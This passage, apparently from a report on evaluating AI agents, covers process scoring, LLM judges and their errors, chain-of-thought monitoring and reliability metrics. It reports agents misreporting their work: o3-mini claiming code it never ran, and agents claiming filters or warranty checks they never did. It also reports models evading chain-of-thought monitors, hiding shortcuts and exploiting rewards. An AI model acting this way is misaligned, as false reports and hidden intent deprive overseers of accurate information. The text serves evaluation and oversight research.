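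The generated milestones were good but incomplete. They included 81.9 per cent of the tool operations that experts considered necessary, and 84.0 per cent of the operations they included were also in the experts' graphs. They covered only 75.3 per cent of the fatal actions. A shop could let a model draft its milestones, but someone would have to make sure they included the identity check.

### Answering a checklist

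Some requirements are easier to state as questions than as points on a route, such as "Did the agent use a calculator?" Gritta and colleagues propose writing a list of yes/no questions for each task, covering the steps that a recommended procedure requires. They name three risks that a score for the final answer can hide:

- Untraceable failures, where nobody can tell which part of a complicated system caused an error.
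- False confidence, where a plausible answer rests on invented or faulty reasoning.
- Knowledge corruption, where unverified information passes into later work.

They connect these risks to four kinds of error they observed: skipping steps, using wrong or outdated information, inventing actions, and reasoning badly. For instance, an agent might take an answer from a paper's abstract when it was supposed to read the whole paper.

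The *compliance score* is the percentage of questions with the answer "yes". Evaluators can also weight the questions by importance. With y = 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", one can write the weighted score as

C = 100 × Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the unweighted score is the case where all the weights are equal. Unlike DynSTEER's milestones, a later check can still earn credit after an earlier one fails.

Gritta and colleagues tested an agent in which one copy of a language model plans and gives instructions and another copy carries them out with tools. They ran it with three OpenAI models from early 2025, all now superseded. The tasks were 15 questions from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, with 99 checks. Because some GAIA answers have leaked onto the internet, the researchers also wrote five new questions with 34 checks.

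One of the new questions is about a Formula 1 race in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone because he knew what he was doing. The agent must work out how many points all drivers older than 28 scored in the next race. To do this, it has to identify the race as the 2012 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, find that the United States Grand Prix came next, look up the results and the drivers' ages, and add the points of five drivers to get 46. Of the 12 questions on the checklist, nine are about whether the agent used suitable tools to search, read or calculate, and three are about whether it named the right race or drivers along the way.

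GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and passed 11 of the 12 checks. It failed the other check because it added up the points itself instead of running code as the procedure required, so its score was 92 unweighted and 84 weighted. GPT-4.1-mini followed the procedure and scored 97, but it got the drivers wrong and so gave the wrong answer. o3-mini scored 25 because it didn't look at the race calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported running the code for the sum.

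The 97 is probably a weighted score, since one failure out of 12 gives 92 without weights. If so, GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for a correct sum done without the tool, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 3 for naming the wrong drivers, and the gap between their scores comes entirely from the weights. Gritta and colleagues deliberately penalised missing tool calls more than faulty reasoning, and they say the right weights depend on the application. A newspaper that wanted the correct total would probably penalise faulty reasoning more than missing tool calls.

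The overall results, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, were as follows.

| Model and questions | Weighted compliance | Unweighted compliance | Judge's agreement with humans (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, new | 79.8 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1, GAIA | 82.6 | 83.1 | 97.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, new | 79.6 | 80.1 | 96.7 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GAIA | 70.2 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 5 of 15 |
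| o3-mini, new | 39.7 | 43.8 | 98.3 | 2 of 5 |
| o3-mini, GAIA | 44.3 | 51.9 | 94.1 | 6 of 15 |

On the GAIA questions, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini, but its weighted compliance was 26 points lower. The compliance gap appears in both sets of questions, so it is unlikely to be due to just one or two tasks.

The study is so small that a single answer on the new questions changes a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The 133 checks also provide less evidence than 133 independent checks would, because an agent that picks the wrong race will then fail several later ones. The judge did well here, but the result depends on the model used. With o3-mini as the judge, agreement with humans on the new questions was only 74.1 per cent.

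Gritta and colleagues consider a language model the only practical judge for logs this long, some of which ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments). That seems too strong for checking whether the agent called a certain tool, since a short program could find the call in the log. DynSTEER already uses such a program for routine checks and calls a language model when a score is low or uncertain. A language model is more useful for a question like "Did the agent explain the refund correctly?"

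### Tracking the state of the task

If evaluators build the environment themselves, they can make it record what each action does. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten imitation websites, including a mail program, a shop and a housing site, with 1,800 tasks. Behind each site is a formal model of its possible states, which cover the current page, the search settings and the details revealed to the agent so far. The agent clicks and types on an ordinary web page. Each action goes to the model, which calculates the next state,

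sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

and redraws the page from it. The log then contains entries such as "search emails" and "open thread" where an ordinary log would list clicks at certain coordinates. No judge has to interpret them.

Every task has exactly one correct item, and many have decoys that look the same in a list and differ only on their own pages. This allows the researchers to split success into two parts. *Exploration* succeeds if the last item that the agent opened before its first attempt at the final action was the correct one. *Execution* is the success rate among runs where exploration succeeded. The overall success rate is therefore

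P(success) = P(explored) × P(success | explored) + P(success without exploring)

| Agent | Success (%) | Exploration (%) | Execution (%) | Average screen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 19.7 |
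| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 14.3 |

The three small agents at the top had similar success rates, between 34 and 37 per cent of tasks, but behaved differently. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl, but more often failed to complete the task after finding it. Fara took by far the fewest actions of the three and saw the smallest share of the relevant information, 76.4 per cent. A developer might therefore train UI-TARS on final actions and get Fara to explore for longer.

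The difference in execution is harder to interpret than the difference in exploration. Each agent's execution rate covers only the tasks where that agent found the item, so the two rates cover different tasks. UI-TARS may have found items in some harder tasks where GUI-Owl did not. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both found the item would avoid this problem.

Chung and colleagues also define success leniently. They count a run as successful if the agent reached the right item with enough information, even if it didn't take the final action. They introduced this rule partly because Fara is trained to stop before it enters payment details. The rule avoids penalising that safety measure, but it means the table doesn't show how often an agent completed the task.

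To find where runs went wrong, the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task and located the last state they shared. For most agents, the most common mistake after that point was opening the wrong item. Other runs failed because the agent acted too early, usually before looking at enough pages.

State tracking doesn't record what the agent noticed. In one task, UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the page of a dress, didn't scroll down to the warranty, and put the dress in the cart while claiming that the warranty was right. A score that treats everything on an open page as seen would credit the agent with checking the warranty. State tracking also requires control over the environment. A shop can add an "identity confirmed" field to its own refund system and count every payment made while the field is empty, but it can't do the same with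 a bank's website.

### Measuring progress without a fixed route

Milestones and checklists still require someone to decide in advance which steps matter. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take a different approach for agents that research questions on the web. They ask how much each step moved the agent towards the known answer. A program converts the answer and everything the agent reads into vectors, and measures their similarity. The *information gain* of step t is

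gₜ = max(0, similarity at step t − highest similarity so far)

If four pages in a row have similarities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the last three gains are 0.3, 0 and 0.2, because each gain is measured from the highest earlier similarity. Any route can score well as long as it keeps finding more relevant material. Two steps in a row without a gain increase the run's penalty, especially if the two pages are similar to each other.

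The complete score for a run is

U = correct × √(E × Q)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. E is efficiency, which falls as the agent takes more costly or redundant steps. Q is the average of two other scores. One measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims in the answer, and the other measures how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information planted by the evaluators. Multiplying E and Q means that a very low score on either pulls down the whole.

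On 500 questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 65.8 per cent correctly and received a utility of 0.65. The smaller AgentFounder-30B answered 60.1 per cent correctly but received a utility of 0.81, the highest among the open-source agents. Chen and colleagues conclude that ranking agents by accuracy alone is misleading.

These averages don't fit the formula. If a wrong answer scores 0 and no run can score more than 1, an agent that is right 60.1 per cent of the time can't average more than 0.601. The figures may cover only the correct runs, but Chen and colleagues don't say which runs they averaged. If so, multiplying each agent's average utility by its share of correct answers gives its average over all tasks. AgentFounder would then get 0.487 and no longer lead its closest open-source rival, WebSailor-V2, which would get 0.488. DeepSeek-V3.1 would still come behind both, at 0.43.

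The score for recovering from misleading information is also hard to interpret. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues compared two agents with recovery scores of 0.81 and 0.65. When every task contained misleading information, the first agent's accuracy fell by 21.2 percentage points and the second's by 20.7. The score may measure how fast an agent recovers, but in this test the agent with the higher score lost about as much accuracy as the other.

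Because the formula multiplies everything by correctness, a careful run with a wrong answer scores the same as a careless one. GPT-4.1-mini's methodical attempt at the Formula 1 question would get 0. Information gain also gives no credit for confirming something the agent has already found. An identity check would also earn no credit, because it brings the agent no closer to knowing the size of the refund. A score that accepts any route can't measure whether the agent followed the rule the shop cares about most.

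### When an unexpected route is a good one

The main objection to process scores is that they penalize agents for taking a sound route that the evaluators didn't think of. Chung and colleagues' own data contain an example. One mail task had several similar emails from the same sender, and the agent had to star the one that mentioned "ProjectAlpha006". The reference path is to search for the sender, open three emails in turn and star the third, which takes seven actions. UI-TARS searched for "ProjectAlpha006" and starred the result. This completed the task in two actions, though UI-TARS took a third to open the folder of starred mail.

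Part of the study measures skills by checking whether an agent used each type of action in the reference path. By that measure, UI-TARS failed to show that it could inspect items because it never opened an email, though most people would call its route better. The split into exploration and execution is less vulnerable to this problem. Multiplying the two rates accounts for almost all of each agent's successes, so successful runs that failed the exploration test made up less than one per cent of any agent's tasks.

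The best reply to the objection is to require a step only where the step itself matters. To test whether it does, evaluators can imagine a run that skips the step but still gets the right result, and ask whether anyone would have reason to complain. The shop would if its agent paid the right customer without checking her identity, because the same behaviour would have paid an impostor. Nobody would have a similar reason to complain if an agent found the right email by a quicker search. Whether the Formula 1 question should require the calculator depends on the setting. A correct sum is enough for a trivia question, but an accounts department may want code that an auditor can run again.

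Even a justified rule can be too narrow. "Call the identity tool first" would fail an agent that refunded a customer who had already logged in securely. It would also pass an agent that called the tool, received "no match" and issued the refund anyway. A better rule is that every refund must follow a successful identity check of the same customer, by any method the shop accepts. The agent can then do everything else in whatever order works.

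This reply doesn't cover every case, because sometimes nobody can check the result. If an agent summarises the evidence on a new drug, the evaluators may have no correct answer to compare it with. Some of their best evidence about the summary's quality is then whether the agent read the trials or only their abstracts. This gives them a reason to require the agent to read the trials, even though a well-informed agent might have written the same summary without doing so.

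When a run's compliance and accuracy diverge, a low process score is better treated as a reason to examine the run than as proof of a fault. Gritta and colleagues recommend examining such runs, since the cause may be a shortcut, a badly written check or a valid route that nobody had foreseen. If the route is valid, the evaluators can change the checklist and rescore the stored logs.

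## How far judges and records can be trusted

Evaluators often use a judge to find a privacy breach or a missing identity check in a long log. They can measure how often the judge is wrong by comparing its answers with human reviewers' answers. They also have to decide which parts of the log to believe, since some of it is the agent's own account of its work.

### What the judge sees

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and longer inputs cost more, so evaluators usually shorten a trajectory before giving it to the judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this for agents that use websites. One existing judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions, but only the last web page, as a screenshot or a written description. Another receives a second model's summaries of what changed from page to page and rates the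 run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

The researchers' own judge also receives the reasoning, the actions and the last page. It answers three questions in a single response: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

A judge that sees only the last page has to rely on the agent's description of the earlier ones. In one run, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column, and the agent opened a product from the first row. The agent claimed in its reasoning that this was the right product, and the judge agreed. A judge of the refund agent could make the same mistake if it saw the call to the identity tool but not the reply "no match".

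Showing the judge more information doesn't always make it more accurate. When GPT-4o mini saw a screenshot of the last page, 64.5 per cent of the runs it judged successful really were. That fell to 62.1 per cent when it also saw a text outline of the page. It found 59 per cent of the runs with repeated actions when it saw neither the screenshot nor the outline, but only 17 per cent when it saw both, although it also raised fewer false alarms. Repeated actions are visible in the list of actions, so the screenshot and outline may only have distracted the judge.

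### How judges compare with experts

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, all now superseded, and had six experts label them. A second expert relabelled some of the runs and agreed about success in 89.3 per cent of cases. They then tested 12 judges and the benchmarks' official programs for scoring the final answer or state. *Precision* is the share of runs a method marked successful that the experts also considered successful. *Recall* is the share of the experts' successes that the method found.

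| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official programs | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, last page as text | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, last page as text | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, last page as text | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3, summaries of changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

No judge reached 70 per cent precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The official programs rejected 44 per cent of the successful runs. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

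The errors also changed the ranking of the agents. On WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, the experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate at 42.3 per cent and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's at 33.3 per cent. The GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0 and 52.6 per cent, overrating the first agent by about 8 points and the second by about 19.

### Why agreement misleads

Researchers often summarise such comparisons by the percentage of cases in which the judge and the human agreed. This percentage can be very misleading when violations are rare. If people label 100 steps and find that 5 break the rules, a judge that always answers "complied" agrees with them 95 per cent of the time but finds none of the violations.

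*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave "yes" and "no" as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that always answers "complied", p_o and p_e are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

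The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that the judge finds. It is the same calculation as recall, applied to violations. These three judges all agree with the human labels on 95 of the 100 steps:

| Judge | Violations found, of 5 | False alarms, of 95 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "complied" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rarely reports a violation | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Reports violations more often | 4 | 4 | 0.59 |

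The shop would probably prefer the last judge, because a person can quickly dismiss four false alarms. Kappa doesn't account for that preference, and it also depends on how common violations are. If half of the steps were violations, the last judge's detection and false-alarm rates would give a kappa of about 0.76. A judge that calls every step a violation has a perfect detection rate, so evaluators need to report that rate together with the number of false alarms.

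By this standard, the 94 to 99 per cent agreement that Gritta and colleagues reported is a good result, since their agents failed at least 17 per cent of the checks. The results for side effects in AgentRewardBench are much worse. Given the last page as text, GPT-4o mini flagged 70.8 per cent of the runs with side effects, but only 7.2 per cent of the runs it flagged had any. The published percentages are consistent with side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs in the main test set, or 6.5 per cent. If that is right, flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise, and the judge's kappa would be about 0.01.

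### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If evaluators know a judge's detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f, they can estimate the true violation rate v from the measured rate m:

v = (m − f) / (d − f)

Suppose that a judge detects 80 per cent of missing identity checks and wrongly reports a missing check in 4 per cent of the runs that included one. Agent A skipped the check in 4 of 100 tasks and agent B in 40 of 100. On average, the judge would report about 7 runs by A and 34 by B. More than half of the reports about A would be false, and the gap between the agents would shrink from 36 runs to 27. The formula recovers the true counts of 4 and 40 from these averages.

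The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both agents. The WebArena results give a reason to doubt this, because the agent with more real successes received the lower score. If the judge had the same error rates for every agent and did better than chance, that agent should have scored higher. Random variation may explain part of the reversal, but a shop that compares two agents should still check its judge against human labels for each of them.

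Rare violations make this check difficult. If the judge finds four of the five violations in a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 28% to 99%. The shop can get more violations by copying compliant logs and removing the identity check, though invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones. People also need to label some runs that the judge passed, because they will never find the violations it missed if they review only the runs it flagged.

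### Agreement with unreliable labels

A judge that agrees with human labels may still be invalid, because the labels can rest on an unstated definition, as they did in the tests of stereotyping. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to research on language models as judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, since researchers mostly validate these judges by correlating their scores with human scores. It is a position paper that reviews other research and reports no new experiments.

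SummEval is a set of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The raters had a definition of fluency, compared five summaries at a time and used a scale from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested judges on this data under different conditions. One used the original definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. Their scales included 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and the judges rated summaries singly or in pairs. A high correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings in such a test doesn't show that both measured the same thing.

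Judges also don't always apply the definition they are given. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models replaced the given criteria with their own interpretations or confused fluency with relevance. Other studies found that judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from related models. In one study of safety judges, small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to classify up to 100 per cent of them as harmless. A judge's written explanation of its score may look convincing even if it doesn't describe how the model arrived at that score.

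A judge's preference for related models matters when a shop compares agents from several companies. It can't explain the WebArena reversal, because there the GPT-4o judge overrated the Qwen agent more than the GPT-4o agent. A judge's weakness against deliberate manipulation matters most when an agent can influence the text the judge reads.

### Differences in severity

Two judges can rank runs in a similar order and still give very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points higher than the human raters did, and the harshest scored them 189 points lower. Correlation can't show this difference, because subtracting 189 from every score leaves the correlation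 unchanged.

Changing the version of a judge had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that updated its judge between two tests could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its agent. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change took about 100. The shop could keep a similar set of labelled trajectories and rescore them whenever the judge changes.

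Repeating the scoring made the average steadier but no more accurate, as in Jacobs and Wallach's example of people who exaggerate their height. How much evaluators need to repeat the scoring depends on what they are comparing. Sunkavalli's essays differed widely in quality, and most of the judges scored each one consistently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes judges that rated each response ten times and gave inconsistent ratings, mostly near the top of the scale. When scores are that close, a small variation can change which response ranks higher.

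### Halo effects

A judge that sees a correct refund may rate the whole run favorably and overlook a privacy breach. This is a *halo effect*, in which a general impression or one conspicuous quality influences the scores for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of separate qualities in their men were too closely correlated. In a profile, the effect makes distinct concepts look more closely related than they are.

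Scores on different criteria can be correlated without a halo, because an agent that carefully checks identities may also be careful with private data. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. If the prediction errors for different criteria are still correlated, that suggests a halo.

When six cheaper models scored all five criteria in one response, the median correlation between these errors was 0.31. When they scored each criterion in a separate call, the median was 0.16, so separate scoring removed about half of the measured halo. The correlation fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli ran this test after the main, pre-registered study.

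People show halo effects too. On two sets of English essays, the AI models' median halo scores were 0.19 and 0.37, while trained human raters' halo scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for models and people, suggested the reverse, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The human scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, so this measure is not suitable for comparing separate studies.

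All these judges scored essays, and the effect may be larger or smaller for agents. A shop can test its own judge in three ways:

- **Score each concept separately.** *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method in order to avoid halo effects. Four concepts and 100 runs then need 400 calls to the judge, where a combined prompt needs 100.
- **Hide the outcome.** The judge scores privacy from a log that ends before the refund succeeds or fails, then scores the complete log. If no breach occurred after the cut, the privacy score should not change. This test doesn't work for the truthfulness of the final report, which the judge can't assess without knowing the outcome.
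- **Change one property at a time.** The shop copies a log and changes only the result, for example from "refund paid" to "payment system unavailable". The average difference in privacy scores between the two versions is a direct estimate of the halo from success.

For the last test, the shop also has to change any later message that mentions the refund, or the judge might lower the score because the log contradicts itself. The reverse test, inserting a privacy breach into a successful run, is also useful. The privacy score should fall and the identity score should stay the same. Scoring each property in a separate call may not fully solve the problem, because a judge that scores only privacy can still see that the refund succeeded.

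### Actions and stated reasoning as evidence

A false record can mislead even a perfect judge. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then claimed in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful. A record of the filter settings written by the website would have shown that the filter was not applied.

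Logs of an agent's actions are more reliable evidence than the agent's own account, but they can be incomplete, and an agent with access to the log files might be able to change them. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing such logs where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage.

You can't always tell from an agent's actions alone why it took them. If a refund agent opens the wrong customer's file, it may have confused two names or gone looking for data it had no right to see. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and this may contain the only direct evidence of which explanation is right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's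 reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

A model can become harder to monitor even as other aspects of its behaviour improve. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. It has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra normally hides its intentions. OpenAI also found that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often overall. It concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

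Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have detected less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but evaluators can't use flag counts to tell which is right without knowing the monitor's detection rate for each model.

A confession in the chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence of cheating than the absence of one is of honesty. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 per cent of its runs and mentions it in 80 per cent of those, and that honest runs never contain a confession. About 2 per cent of the runs without a confession then involve cheating. If the agent mentions only 40 per cent of its cheating, that figure rises to about 6 per cent, even though the agent cheats no more often.

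### Using process scores in training

Developers can also use process scores to train an agent. In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can depend on the outcome, the process or both.

Early research on mathematics made process rewards look promising. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using school problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but avoiding faulty reasoning behind correct answers required feedback on the steps or a model that imitated it. The best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work to 3.4 per cent.

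*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, generating 1,860 solutions to each and having a scoring model choose one. A scoring model trained on human labels for individual steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained only on final answers. The study used these scores to select solutions, not as rewards for training the model that wrote the solutions.

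In both studies the steps were part of the solution, and a reader could check whether each one followed from the last. An agent's reasoning about what it intends to do is harder to check. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions a forbidden shortcut, the agent can raise its reward by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training may encourage either, and in the second case the agent still takes the shortcut but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

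According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it. Separate monitors can still read the reasoning and alert people, because their findings don't directly affect the reward. However, if developers repeatedly choose the training runs with the fewest alerts, they may still create some pressure to evade monitoring, though it would be weaker.

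Developers have broken this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses cases in which graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. An evaluator who relies on stated reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, including any such accidents.

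Even with the chain of thought kept out of the reward, the remaining process scores can still be unsafe to use as targets. An agent may learn to exploit any mistake a judge makes consistently. If the judge reads only messages to customers, for example, training gives the agent no reason to keep private data out of its internal notes. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports anecdotally that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to exploit their rewards as the company scaled up reinforcement learning.

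Some steps are safer for the refund shop to reward than others. A program can verify whether a successful identity check came before each payment, and the agent can't satisfy it by describing a check that never happened. To reward privacy, the shop could train the agent with one judge and evaluate it with human reviewers or a different judge. It would also need people to label new trajectories after training, because the judge's detection rate for the old agent may not hold for an agent that has learned from the judge's scores.

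## Measuring behaviour over repeated runs

In 2024, ten journalists asked the same question of a New York City chatbot that advised businesses, and it gave them different wrong answers. A single conversation would have revealed a wrong answer but not the inconsistency. Similarly, a single run of a refund agent shows whether it paid the right customer that time, but not whether it would do so again or what it would do if the payment system timed out.

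Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics for such properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They group the metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns they found in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency of results

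*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. With T tasks, and pₜ as the success rate on task t, the score is

C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two more refund agents, D and E, attempt ten tasks five times each. D succeeds in four of the five runs on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 on each task and overall. E always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two, so it scores 1. Both agents succeed in 80 per cent of runs. If the two tasks E fails are both refunds to gift cards, the shop can send those requests to its staff. It cannot do the same for D, whose failures could occur on any task.

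If each of D's runs has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all of k runs pass^k, and the chance of succeeding in at least one of them pass@k. D's pass@5 is over 99.9 per cent. A shop that can recognise a failed refund and safely try again might therefore prefer D to E, because E would fail the same two tasks on every attempt, while allowing D two attempts would leave only 4 per cent of requests unfinished.

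The formula above corrects an error in the original preprint, which divided the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p) but estimated the variance with a method that gives a slightly larger figure. With five runs, the ratio came to 1.25 for every task with mixed results. One minus this ratio is negative, and the program raised negative scores to 0, so D would have scored 0, as if its results were completely random. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the current results, credits four outside readers with finding the error.

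The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. With K runs per task and a true success rate of p, its expected value is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent with a true 80 per cent chance of success on every task would average a consistency score of 0.49 with five runs per task, but about 0.37 with 100. The average is higher with five runs because luck makes some tasks look perfectly consistent. This difference isn't an error, since Princeton University intends the score to describe the observed runs, but evaluators shouldn't compare scores from different numbers of runs.

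Outcome consistency is also a poor measure of whether an agent follows a rule. If the shop applied this measure to the identity check, an agent that never checked anyone's identity would score 1. A more useful measure would be the share of tasks in which every run included the check. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly call for reporting results over all k runs, and count policy violations and privacy breaches as failures even when the outcome is correct.

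### Comparing sequences of actions

Rabanser and colleagues use two metrics to compare the steps taken in different runs of the same task. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, both compare only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

One metric ignores order. It works out what share of each run's actions were searches, payments and so on, and measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon distance. The score is 1 minus the average distance. The other metric counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence into the other. For a pair of runs, it is

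1 − number of changes / length of the longer sequence

If the refund agent swaps the identity check and the order lookup in one of two five-step runs, the pair scores 1 on the first metric and 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 on the second. The scores are the same if the agent instead checks identity just after paying, which breaks the shop's rule. These metrics can show that an agent's procedure varies, but someone has to read the logs or write a rule to tell whether the variation matters.

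Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent for which the order of steps does matter. It sometimes charges the customer's card before checking the stock, and if something interrupts it in between, the customer has paid for an item that may be out of stock. They suggest leaving these metrics out of the total for open-ended work, where several routes are acceptable.

The last consistency metric covers resources such as time and money. For each resource, the evaluators divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then average these ratios and calculate

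C_res = exp(−average ratio)

If costs and times typically vary by half their mean, the score is 0.61.

### Adding faults and changing the wording

The three robustness metrics compare the agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

To test *fault robustness*, a program intercepts the agent's tool calls and simulates a fault in 20 per cent of them. Most of these faults are timeouts, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or lost connections. In a few cases, the tool returns incomplete, garbled or empty data.

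This test may be milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30 per cent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 per cent on the second and 70 per cent on the third. All three retries fail only 10.5 per cent of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in about 2 per cent of calls. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, about two thirds of runs with 20 tool calls would expose the agent to no faults, apart from short delays. High scores would therefore be weak evidence that agents can handle a real breakdown.

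*Environment robustness* concerns format changes that keep the meaning. In an airline task, the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". The tools' parameters also get new names, so the agent has to adapt its calls.

For *prompt robustness*, GPT-4o writes five rewordings of each task, imitating real users' typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. One original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two steps of the task. The filtering that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes stray formatting and very short texts, so it wouldn't catch this. People would have to check that each rewording still sets the same task.

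The upper limit of 1 also introduces a small bias. Chance drops in performance under changed conditions lower the score, but chance gains can't raise it above 1, so an agent that the changes don't affect at all will average slightly less than 1.

### Checking confidence against results

After each task, the evaluators ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its solution was correct. The agent can see its whole trajectory when it answers. The predictability metrics compare this confidence, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

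*Calibration* measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The evaluators sort the tasks into ten bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They weight each gap by the bin's share of the tasks, add the weighted gaps, and subtract the total from 1. If an agent claims 90 per cent confidence in one bin and succeeds on 55 per cent of the tasks there, the gap for that bin is 0.35.

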